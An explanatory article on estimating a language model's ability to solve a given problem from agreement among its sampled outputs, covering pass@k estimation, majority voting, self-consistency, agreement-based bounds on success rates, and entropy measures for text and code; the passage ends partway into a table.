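# Estimating a language model's capability on a given problem from agreement among its sampled outputs

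## What does it mean to say that a model can solve a problem?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a sampling procedure draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. The temperature setting controls how much the draw varies. Near zero, the procedure nearly always takes the most probable token, and higher settings make less probable tokens come up more often. A sample is one complete output for a fixed prompt and fixed settings. If a model is given a hard mathematics question a hundred times, the hundred samples may all end in the same number, or in thirty different ones. This pattern of agreement gives some evidence about whether the model can solve the question, and observing it doesn't require an answer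 key.

Scoring a sample requires ground truth, such as a reference answer for a mathematics question or a hidden suite of tests for a program. Benchmarks include ground truth, but users usually don't have it, since someone who already had the answer would have little reason to ask. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes an ordinary case in which a programmer uses a model for autocomplete, has no tests to run, and wants a single completion. Estimating capability without ground truth means using the samples alone to estimate how they would have scored. Even with ground truth, "can solve it" has more than one meaning.

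### Three targets

The success rate p is the probability that one sample is correct. A user who asks once and accepts the answer cares only about p.

A user who can check outputs easily, say with a proof checker, needs just one correct output among n samples. If the samples are independent and each is correct with probability p, the probability that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises quickly with n.

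A user who cannot check outputs may take the most frequent answer among them, called the "majority" answer even if it makes up less than half of the samples. The model then solves the problem if the majority answer is correct. This depends on both p and how the wrong samples are spread across different answers.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. In how many ways can six people sit at a round table if two of them refuse to sit next to each other, and rotations count as the same seating? The answer is 72. A solver who forgets that the table is round and counts seatings in a row gets 480. Suppose three models have the following tendencies, with all remaining samples spread thinly over other numbers.

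| Model | Samples giving 72 (success rate) | Samples giving 480 | At least one of 10 correct | Majority of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.97 | about 0.04 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.97 | above 0.999 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.18 | about 0 |

Models A and B have the same success rate, and so the same chance of producing at least one correct answer in any given number of samples, yet majority voting works for B and fails for A. Drawing more samples will not make voting work for A. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of majority voting converges to a limit that depends only on the model's distribution over answers. Model C rarely produces 72 in a single sample, but it has a 98% chance of producing it at least once in 200 samples.

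The gap is just as wide in real data. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the methods they tried for picking an answer without the answer key (majority voting and scoring by a separate reward model) improved at most from 40.50% to 41.41%. So for more than half of the problems, the model could produce the right answer but majority voting did not select it.

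If a model "can" solve a problem whenever at least one of n samples is correct, the claim means nothing unless it specifies n. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every sequence a probability above zero will solve every problem in unlimited attempts. Guessing can also produce correct answers, especially when there are few possible values. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, examined a set of probability questions whose test answers took only 30 distinct values, and an ordinary base model solved every one within 8,192 samples. Uniform guessing among 30 values would have a 97% chance of finding the answer to any given question within 100 tries. Dragoi and colleagues prefer to set a reliability threshold τ and count the problems whose success rate reaches it.

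But guessing does not explain every correct answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the reasoning behind rare correct answers on grade-school word problems. Of 25 questions that a base model got right less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one sample with valid reasoning. Lucky guesses are rare in programming problems, because a program must pass a whole test suite.

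The choice of target can reverse a ranking. Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The trained versions scored higher with one attempt, but the base models scored higher with tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Such training does not always produce this reversal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a method that raises the scores at both 1 and 256 attempts. Some researchers choose a target to fit the task. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) draw five samples per question. They label an open-ended mathematics question solvable if any sample is correct, but a multiple-choice science question solvable only if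 at least three are, because guessing is much more likely to succeed on multiple-choice questions.

### Estimating pass@k

The probability that at least one of k samples is correct goes by the name pass@k, and pass@1 is just the success rate. Suppose an evaluator has drawn n samples for a problem and ground truth marks c of them correct. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k by imagining a random handful of k samples from those n. There are C(n, k) possible handfuls, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain no correct sample. So

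pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If n = 10 samples include c = 2 correct ones, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten samples, and 56 of them include neither correct sample, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78.

Plugging the observed rate into the earlier formula gives 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67, but Chen and colleagues show that this method gives a downward-biased estimate of pass@k. Because (1 − x)^k is a convex function of x, sampling error in the observed rate raises the estimated failure probability on average. The handful formula is unbiased, but it is still noisy when n is small. Two successes in ten are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.56.

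### What n samples cannot resolve

Low success rates pose a more basic difficulty, because the smallest nonzero rate that can be measured with n samples is 1/n. If the true rate is 0.001, a hundred samples will contain no successes about 90% of the time, and the evaluator will see the same result as for an impossible problem. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a different kind of rare output, showing that a 95% chance of at least one hit at a rate of 0.001 requires about 3,000 samples.

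Making more attempts shifts this limit but does not remove it. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reports that, in data from Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of 140 competitive-programming problems. The model may be unable to solve some of those problems, and it may solve others once in 100,000 attempts.

The handful formula works only up to k = n, so anyone who wants pass@1000 from 50 samples must extrapolate. Brown and colleagues fitted smooth curves, related to power laws, to the results of whole benchmarks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found power laws surprising here because the chance that all k attempts fail on a problem with success rate p is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, far faster than a power law. Their explanation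 is that the chance of failure falls exponentially at a different rate for each problem, but there are enough very hard problems, with success rates close to zero, to slow the fall of the average.

That suggests modelling the spread of difficulty directly. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) assume that success rates across a benchmark follow a beta distribution (a flexible two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1). They fit it to the observed counts of successes and draw extra samples for the problems with the fewest successes so far. Their forecasts were closer to the results from 10,000 real samples per problem than those from straight-line fits on logarithmic scales, which sometimes predicted pass rates above 1.

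Singh and Singh examine how much of such a forecast comes from the data and how much from the assumed distribution. When only the pooled counts from n samples per problem are available, the data determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success rates (its mean, the mean of its square, and so on). Distributions that share these moments can still give different values of pass@k for every k above n, and adding more problems does not help. With 16 samples per problem, the failure rate at 1,000 attempts was ambiguous by a factor of 1.5 in the best of the four cases they examined and by a factor of more than 2,600 in the worst. They do not reject forecasts like that of Kazdan and colleagues, which may predict well, but they object to treating them as measurements.

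These forecasts are even less reliable for a single problem. If none of the samples for that problem were correct, its forecast depends mostly on how hard the other problems were. All of these methods also need a count of correct samples, which a user without ground truth does not have.

### Capability under a protocol

The quantity p is a property of the model, the problem and the protocol. The protocol consists of the prompt, the tools, the token budget, the temperature and the scorer. Singh and Singh call p an operational quantity because changing the length limit or the scoring program changes what it measures.

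Whether a model solves a problem can depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. In *TaskEval*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2024) wrote 18 prompts for each of a set of coding tasks and ran them on five models. All five solved one database task with its original prompt, which included an example that nearly gave away the answer. Over the 18 rewordings, though, the task scored 0.75 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, where higher is harder. On another task, checking whether a list is in order, all five failed with the original prompt, but the difficulty over the rewordings was only 0.17. It helped to state the rule about duplicates as "appears more than twice".

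Token limits matter because a long response may be cut off before it finishes. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, show three responses from Qwen3-8B to the same question, which asks for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019^8 + 1. One response reached the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another gave the wrong answer, 353, after 3,032 tokens, and the third was still testing small primes when it hit the limit of 4,096. The share of finished responses that are correct would be 100% with a limit of 2,000 tokens but is 50% with a limit of 4,096, while the share of all three that are correct is one third in both cases. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat correct, incorrect and unfinished as separate outcomes.

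The best sampling temperature depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. For one model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where more varied samples help because only one has to be correct. What counts as a sample depends on the tools the model is given. When Brown and colleagues tested a model on real software repairs, each sample was a whole session of navigating and editing a code repository through a software framework. The scorer can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues checked 122 competitive-programming problems and found that 35 had supposedly correct reference solutions that failed the benchmark's own tests.

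Published scores usually average over many problems, which can hide a model's success rate on the particular problem a user cares about. Dragoi and colleagues illustrate this with two models that both score 0.5 on a benchmark. The first has a success rate of 0.5 on every problem, while the second has a success rate of 1 on half the problems and 0 on the rest. With ten attempts per problem, the first model solves 99.9% of the problems and the second still solves 50%. The benchmark score therefore matches the first model's success rate on every problem but never matches the second's. An estimate for a single problem has to come from something observable about that problem.

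### Self-consistency

One such observable, agreement among sampled answers, comes from a method for improving accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models to write out their reasoning, drew 40 samples per question, discarded the reasoning, and returned the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4% with this method, up from 56.5% when it always took the most probable next token. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers.

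Wang and colleagues also reported that the majority share, the fraction of samples that give the most common answer, correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K. They proposed treating a low share as a sign that the model is unsure. Computing the share doesn't require knowing the correct answer, only a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers but harder for programs, which researchers can compare by running them on generated tests.

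A correlation between agreement and accuracy does not give a probability of success. Converting agreement into a probability requires calibration on problems with known answers. Among the invented models, the majority answer's share is 0.90 for C, 0.45 for A and 0.30 for B, so ranking them by agreement puts the weakest model first and the only one whose majority answer is correct last. The example was designed to make agreement misleading, and on GSM8K higher agreement went with higher accuracy.

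## Why does agreement among samples carry information about success?

Wang and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis behind self-consistency with a question that asks for the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile ride, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When PaLM-540B took the most probable token at every step, its response left out the second stop and answered 60 − 20 = 40. Two sampled responses reached 25 by different arithmetic. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Two different calculations would be unlikely to give the same answer if both were wrong.

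To turn this intuition into an argument, we must assume that the samples are independent draws, that each input has one right output, and that wrong outputs are spread across many different answers. The argument depends most on the last assumption, which is also the hardest to check without an answer key.

### The premises

Whether samples are independent depends mostly on how they are drawn. Separate calls with the same prompt give independent samples, because no response influences another. Samples are not independent if the model can read its earlier answers in the conversation, or if the server returns a stored response. At a temperature near zero, samples can still be independent, but their agreement is useless as evidence of success because nearly all of them will be the same response whether or not it is right.

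Samples drawn independently from a model can still share the same error. Two people who solve a problem separately may have learned from different teachers, but a hundred samples all come from one model. If training left the model with a misconception, that misconception is part of the distribution every sample comes from, and independent sampling does not remove it.

The premise that only one output is right holds for most questions with a numerical answer, as long as equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 are counted as the same answer. It fails for a task such as "return any prime factor of n". For n = 15, two correct programs can disagree, with one returning 3 and the other 5.

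Samples can also agree on a wrong answer because the request is unclear. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, discuss a task from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, in which the program must return the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number in the list, but the benchmark's tests require the largest integer. Both readings fit the description. Richter and Papadakis also tried three models on versions of MBPP with deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. Disagreement rose on average, but ten sampled programs still behaved identically on 50% to 73% of these tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw.

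*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for choosing among sampled programs, explicitly assumes that wrong answers scatter. Incorrect programs are assumed to be often diverse, so that two of them will rarely agree by chance. The paper compares this to the assumptions of RANSAC, an older algorithm for finding a consensus in noisy data. The case for scatter is strongest for programs, because two wrong programs count as agreeing only if they match on every test, and there are many ways to write a program that fails.

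Agreement can also mislead, because mistakes are often systematic. For example, samples that treat a round table as a straight row will all count 480 seatings. The format of the question matters too. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all wrong samples agree, and a question with four options has only three wrong answers among which errors can spread.

### Pairwise agreement

Pairwise agreement, written A, is the probability that two independently drawn samples give the same answer. If the model gives answer a with probability q(a), then two samples both give a with probability q(a)². Adding this up over all possible answers gives

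A = Σ q(a)².

The right answer has probability p, the success rate, so it contributes p² to the sum. The rest comes from the wrong answers and depends on how they are distributed.

A model might have a success rate of 0.4 on each of two problems. On the first, its errors are spread over twelve wrong answers, each with probability 0.05. On the second, its errors are all the same wrong answer, which has probability 0.6.

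| | Scattered errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate p | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Pairwise agreement A | 0.16 + 12 × 0.0025 = 0.19 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 |
| Most likely answer | right | wrong |
| Majority of 9 samples correct | about 0.82 | about 0.27 |
| Majority of 25 samples correct | about 0.99 | about 0.15 |
| Matching pair of samples correct | 0.84 | 0.31 |

The samples agree more often on the problem where the majority answer is wrong, and the last row shows how this happens. When errors are scattered, two matching samples are right with probability 0.16/0.19, or 0.84, so a match is strong evidence of correctness. When all the errors give the same wrong answer, that probability is 0.16/0.52, or 0.31, so an answer that two samples agree on is less likely to be right than the answer from a single sample, which is right with probability 0.4.

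In general, a matching pair is correct with probability p²/A, which is greater than p exactly when p is greater than A. A is the average probability of a sampled answer, so a match raises the chance that the answer is correct when the right answer is more probable than the average sampled answer.

Agreement can nevertheless rank problems correctly if errors scatter in the same way on all of them. When the wrong answers share the remaining probability equally among m possibilities,

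A = p² + (1 − p)²/m.

This agreement rises with p as long as the right answer is more likely than each wrong one. With m = 12, success rates of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 give agreements of about 0.19, 0.50 and 0.81. An observer could therefore use the formula to estimate the success rate from the agreement, but the estimate would be wrong for the problem with the shared error. There, A = 0.52 would give an estimated success rate of about 0.72, when the real one is 0.4.

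A majority vote's accuracy depends on how errors are distributed, but many evaluation logs record only whether each sample was correct. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) shows that such a record generally gives only upper and lower bounds on the vote's accuracy and on how much additional votes would help. On SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, the bounds were less than half as wide when the log also included the number of samples with no answer and the number of options per question. The vote's accuracy can be computed exactly from the counts for each answer.

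### More samples favour the most likely answer

When a model's most likely answer is wrong, as with model A in the round-table example, drawing more samples will not correct the majority vote. *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) gives a short derivation of this. By the law of large numbers, the fraction of samples that give an answer approaches the model's probability of giving it. With enough samples, the majority vote therefore selects the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct.

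The convergence is fast. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a bound in terms of the margin γ, the gap in probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up. With K votes and m possible answers, the vote returns the most likely answer with probability at least

1 − (m − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2).

On the problem with scattered errors, the margin is 0.35 and there are thirteen possible answers, so the upper bound on the failure probability with 100 votes is 0.026.

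*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) uses a sharper bound, which replaces γ²/2 with −log(1 − (√u − √v)²), where u and v are the probabilities of the most likely answer and the runner-up. For the same problem and the same 100 votes, the upper limit on the failure probability drops below one in a million. It drops because the errors are scattered across different answers. For a given margin, sampling noise is less likely to lift a rival into the lead when each rival is rare.

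Li and Long also prove the converse, that if a wrong answer is the most likely one, the chance that the vote picks the right answer shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. On the problem with the shared error, the right answer wins the vote about 15% of the time with 25 samples and about 2% of the time with 101.

The most common answer among the samples is sometimes wrong. Li and Long drew nine samples per problem from two models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. A wrong answer won the vote on 28.4% of the problems for one model and 27.2% for the other. For each model, these included 6.6% of all problems, on which at least one sample was correct but was outvoted. The same can happen with programs. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes a competitive-programming problem on which the dominant wrong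 program outvotes a correct one.

An average can hide such losses. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Voting over 64 samples was less accurate than taking a single sample on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 0.342 to 0.369 for the first model. A few large gains can outweigh many small losses because voting pushes the success rate on each question towards 0 or 1. Voting can lower a success rate of 0.2 by at most 0.2 when a wrong answer is most common, but it can raise a success rate of 0.5 by 0.5 when the right answer is most common.

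### Bounds that do not need scatter

Part of the argument requires no assumption about how errors are distributed. If one program classifies 1900 as a leap year and another does not, at least one of them is wrong, and a reader can tell this without knowing the rule for century years.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, build a measure on this observation. They imagine drawing an input at random from some distribution of typical inputs. The error E is the probability that a sampled program gives the wrong output on that input. The incoherence I is the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on it. Measuring E requires a reference program, but measuring I requires only the samples and some inputs to run them on. They prove that

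I ≤ 2E.

Let f and g be the two sampled programs, x the input, and r(x) the right output. If f(x) and g(x) differ, at least one of the programs is wrong on x. Each program is wrong with probability E, so the probability that at least one is wrong is no greater than the sum, 2E. The probability that f(x) and g(x) differ is therefore also at most 2E.

If two sampled programs disagree on 30% of inputs, the error is at least 15%, however the wrong outputs are distributed. The proof assumes that both programs have the same probability of being wrong and that each input has only one right output, but it doesn't require the programs to be independent. If a task accepts any prime factor, for example, several outputs can be right, so programs can disagree often even when the error is zero.

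Valentin and colleagues prove a parallel result for whole programs, in which two programs count as different if their outputs differ on at least one input, and a program counts as wrong if it is wrong on at least one input. Here 1 − E is the success rate p and 1 − I is the pairwise agreement A between complete behaviours, so the inequality becomes p ≤ (1 + A)/2.

A slightly different argument gives a tighter limit. Two independent samples that are both right must agree, and they are both right with probability p². Hence A is at least p², and

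p ≤ √A.

The limit √A is never worse than the limit (1 + A)/2, because (1 + A)/2 − √A equals (1 − √A)²/2, which cannot be negative. For the problem with scattered errors, √A is 0.44 and (1 + A)/2 is about 0.60, while the true success rate is 0.40. For the problem with the shared error, the limits are 0.72 and 0.76. The square-root limit holds in both cases, but it is close to the true success rate when errors scatter and loose when they coincide.

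No finite set of inputs can show that two programs always behave alike. Programs that differ only on an untested input will seem to agree, so testing tends to overstate A. This raises the upper bound on p, but the bound still holds. Sampling error is a separate problem, because the inequality applies to the true value of A, which ten samples estimate only roughly.

Agreement sets no corresponding lower bound on p, because all the samples may agree on a wrong answer, in which case A is 1 and p is 0. High agreement still narrows the possible values of p. The most likely answer always has a probability of at least A, since A is a weighted average of the answers' probabilities and an average cannot exceed its largest value. If that answer is right, p is at least A, and if it is wrong, p is at most 1 − A. With A = 0.9, the success rate must be either at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, but agreement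 alone cannot show which.

### Sixteen models without an answer key

Valentin and colleagues tested how much error can be detected from incoherence in practice. They ran 16 models from six vendors, ranging from small ones such as Ministral 8B to Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two benchmarks. HumanEval has 164 handwritten Python tasks, and the checked version of MBPP has 426. Each model wrote ten programs per task at a temperature of 0.6. They generated 1,000 inputs per task by randomly changing the benchmark's own test inputs, such as by altering a number or swapping two elements of a list. They estimated incoherence by comparing the outputs of randomly chosen pairs of programs, and error by comparing the outputs of randomly chosen programs with those of the benchmark's reference solution.

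Averaged over the models, the programs disagreed with one another on 69% of the MBPP tasks with some measured error and 66% of such HumanEval tasks. Valentin and colleagues call this the detection rate. They report no false alarms, which follows from the inequality because zero error implies zero incoherence. The guarantee depends on the premise of one right output, and they acknowledge that a benchmark may contain ambiguous descriptions or faulty reference solutions.

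Mean error was lower on tasks where the samples showed no disagreement (zero incoherence), but it was not zero. On MBPP, it was 19% on these tasks, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval, it was 4.7%, compared with 10.5%. Incoherence and error were moderately correlated across tasks, at 0.56 for MBPP and 0.69 for HumanEval.

The results behind these averages vary widely. In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, a longer version of the study, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) report detection rates from 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet on HumanEval to 94% for Llama 3 8B on MBPP. For Claude 4 Opus on HumanEval, the mean error was 6.3% over all tasks and 6.0% over those with zero incoherence, so agreement among its programs gave almost no information. The signal was weak for both Claude models because their programs rarely disagreed, even when they were wrong.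 Low error does not always weaken the signal, since DeepSeek-Coder R1 had an error of 7.2% on HumanEval and a detection rate of 75%.

The figures also give a rough check on whether wrong outputs scatter. If wrong outputs never coincided, two programs would agree on an input only when both were right. That is no more likely than one of them being right, so incoherence would be at least as large as error. Measured incoherence was smaller, averaging 12% on MBPP, against an error of 30%, and 5.6% on HumanEval, against 10.5%. Wrong outputs therefore coincided often. Some coincidence is unavoidable, since a function that returns true or false has only one wrong output for each input. The procedure also compared a program with itself about one time in ten, too rarely to explain the gap.

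### Ranking models without labels

Valentin and colleagues ranked the 16 models by the share of tasks with any measured error, which needs reference solutions, and again by the share with any measured incoherence, which does not. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, where 1 would mean identical order. They conclude that an evaluation based on incoherence can reliably replace one based on reference solutions. Researchers could then compare models on new tasks for which nobody has written answers, which would avoid answers leaking into training data.

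That conclusion depends on how one measures the two quantities. The longer version of the study also gives each model's mean error and mean incoherence, and the rankings by these two means have a correlation of about 0.88 on HumanEval but only about 0.57 on MBPP. On MBPP, Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest mean incoherence, 4.5%, but two models had a lower mean error. Llama 4 Maverick ranked third by incoherence and eleventh by error. Richter and Papadakis object more generally that a measure based on agreement will overvalue a model that is consistently wrong.

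Even a perfect ranking of models would be little help in judging a single problem. The ranking is based on each model's share of tasks with disagreement, averaged over hundreds of tasks. If samples agree on a wrong answer about equally often for every model, the ranking can still be correct. But a user with one problem has no other tasks to average over, so agreement on a wrong answer would mislead them.

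### Sample count and temperature

Drawing more programs reveals more disagreement. Valentin and colleagues varied the number of programs per task for GPT-4o and kept the other settings fixed.

| Programs per task | Detection rate, MBPP | Detection rate, HumanEval | Cost for MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% | $1.76 |
| 5 | 64% | 58% | $4.40 |
| 10 | 72% | 70% | $8.81 |
| 25 | 77% | 83% | $22.03 |
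| 50 | 81% | 82% | $43.95 |

A second program exposed more than a third of the faulty tasks on MBPP. After ten programs, each further gain required many more. Adding test inputs helped less. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 raised the detection rate from 68% to 74% on MBPP and from 66% to 72% on HumanEval.

Raising the temperature takes almost no extra compute and had a larger effect. The detection rate rose from 54% to 81% on MBPP and from 56% to 76% on HumanEval when the temperature was raised from 0.2 to 1.0. But the success rate also depends on the temperature, so some of the extra disagreement at 1.0 may come from errors that the model would not make at 0.2.

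Raising the temperature or sampling more programs makes unanimous wrong answers less common but doesn't eliminate them. Richter and Papadakis counted the tasks on which every program from GPT-4.1-mini behaved the same way and was wrong. On MBPP, with ten programs per task, these made up 15.1% of tasks at a temperature of 0.2 and 10.3% at 1.0. At a temperature of 0.8, increasing the number of programs from 10 to 25 reduced the share from 11.1% to 8.5% on MBPP and from 32.4% to 26.4% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of harder competition problems.

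If the model's incoherence were ε or more, the chance of seeing no disagreement in N independent comparisons would be at most (1 − ε)^N. Ruling out an incoherence of 1% or more with 95% confidence therefore takes 299 comparisons without a disagreement. Richter and Papadakis make a similar calculation for the chance that a new sample behaves differently from all those seen so far, and arrive at about 300 programs per task. For the 378 tasks in their version of MBPP, they estimate that this would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten programs per task. Even with that many samples, agreement would show only that the model is consistent and would place no limit on its error.

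### Unreliable does not mean unable

Disagreement proves that some samples are wrong, but the model may still be able to solve the problem. √A is an upper bound on a single sample's success rate, not on the accuracy of the majority vote or the chance that at least one sample is correct. On the invented problem with scattered errors, agreement is low enough to show that a single sample will be right less than half the time. Even so, the majority vote of 25 samples is right about 99% of the time, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of ten samples is correct.

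Even if A is only 0.01, the success rate could be as high as 0.1. At that rate, the model would produce at least one correct output in 50 attempts with a probability above 0.99. But the success rate could also be zero, so we can't tell from A whether further sampling is worthwhile.

The detection rates also need careful interpretation, because Valentin and colleagues count a task as faulty if they measure any error on it, even if most of the programs are right. If nine of ten programs are correct on every input and the tenth is wrong on every input, random pairs will disagree 18% of the time. The method will flag the task, although a single sample has a 90% chance of being right and a majority vote would succeed. If all ten programs contained the same mistake, the measured incoherence would be zero.

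## How is agreement between programs or answers measured?

Measuring agreement requires a rule for grouping samples that count as the same and a formula that turns the groups into a number. The rule is easy to write for numerical answers, which a script can put in a standard form and compare. It is harder for answers written as sentences, and hardest for programs, because two programs with almost no code in common can do the same thing.

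### Three formulas

Suppose ten samples answer the round-table question with 72 six times, 480 twice, and 120 and 600 once each. The majority share is 6/10 = 0.6 and the number of clusters is 4. A third common measure is entropy. If s_i is the share of samples in cluster i, the entropy is

H = −Σ s_i ln s_i.

The Shannon entropy of the samples is 0 when all ten agree and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 when all ten differ. When they fall into groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, it is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 1.09.

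These measures can rank two problems in opposite orders. Suppose the answers to another question split five, four and one.

| Split of ten samples | Majority share | Entropy | Clusters | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.09 | 4 | 16 of 45 |
| 5, 4, 1 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 3 | 16 of 45 |

The samples agree more on the round-table question when agreement is measured by majority share. They agree more on the other question when it is measured by entropy or cluster count, because that question has fewer competing answers. The number of matching pairs is the same for both. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) notes that average pairwise agreement can be the same for one dominant group with a few outliers and for several balanced groups. Majority share gives the better ranking here for someone who plans to return the majority answer, since the other question's lead of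 five to four could easily be sampling noise.

### Chance and sampling error

When a question has few possible answers, samples often agree even if the model is guessing. Ten random guesses among four options always give a majority share of at least 0.3, and the average is 0.42. On a yes-or-no question, the average is 0.62. A majority share of 0.6 is therefore about what guessing produces on a yes-or-no question, but far more than it would produce on an open numerical question.

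Small samples also add noise. If the model gives an answer with probability q, the share of that answer among n samples has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). With q = 0.8 and n = 10 this is 0.13, so a second set of ten samples could easily give a share of 0.7 or 0.9. With a hundred samples, the standard error falls to 0.04.

The majority share also tends to be too high when two answers are nearly tied, because it is always calculated from whichever answer happens to be ahead in the sample. Entropy estimated from a small sample tends to be too low, which also overstates agreement. Ten samples cannot give an entropy above ln 10 ≈ 2.30, even if the model spreads its answers evenly over a thousand possibilities and its true entropy is ln 1000 ≈ 6.91.

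### Free text grouped by meaning

"Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" give the same answer, but exact matching would count them as different. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) instead clusters answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same cluster if a language model judges that each entails the other in the context of the question. The procedure compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none match. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over the resulting clusters.

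The main version of the method weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to its tokens. A discrete version counts the answers in each cluster, as in the round-table example. The two versions performed similarly, so a user who cannot see token probabilities can use the discrete version with little loss in performance.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, ranging from trivia to biomedicine and arithmetic word problems. They drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 1 and used the entropy to predict whether a separate answer, drawn at a temperature of 0.1, was correct. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with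 0.691 for an entropy computed from the token probabilities without grouping by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for wrong answers that vary from sample to sample, not for consistent errors.

Grouping answers by meaning requires a decision about how much detail matters. A model asked for the year or date that a British broadcaster launched its digital service answered 1998 in some samples and 1 October 1998 in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers fell into two clusters and the entropy was high, even though for most purposes the model had given one answer.

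Long texts are even harder to compare, because two of them can agree on some points and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 factual claims from biographies written by GPT-4, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions.

### Why text comparison fails for programs

Comparing the text of two programs is an unreliable way to tell whether they do the same thing. Ren and colleagues compare a function that finds the largest number in a list with one that finds the smallest. The two can differ by a single character, > in place of <, so methods that compare text treat them as nearly identical. A loop and a recursive function, on the other hand, may look very different but always return the same result.

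*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on 1,711 problems, of which 1,055 were in Python, 386 in Java and 270 in SQL, a database query language. Five models from OpenAI and Google each wrote one program per problem by always choosing the most probable token, then ten more at a temperature of 1.0. The paper tested how well each measure predicted whether the first program was correct.

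One of these measures was semantic entropy computed with a text-inference model, a small model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. The model put all eleven programs in a single cluster for over 80% of the Python and SQL problems, because such models cannot reliably distinguish programs that behave differently. When all the programs are in one cluster, the entropy is zero whether they are right or wrong, so it cannot help predict which are correct.

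### A language model as judge

Bouchard and colleagues replaced the text-inference model with a general-purpose language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it whether two programs would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs. They call the entropy of the resulting clusters functional entropy. The table compares it with two scores that need only the token probabilities of the first program. Sequence probability is the geometric mean of those probabilities. The least-certain-token score uses the position where the model spread its probability most evenly over the leading candidates. Each cell gives the range of AUROC over the five models.

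| Measure | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
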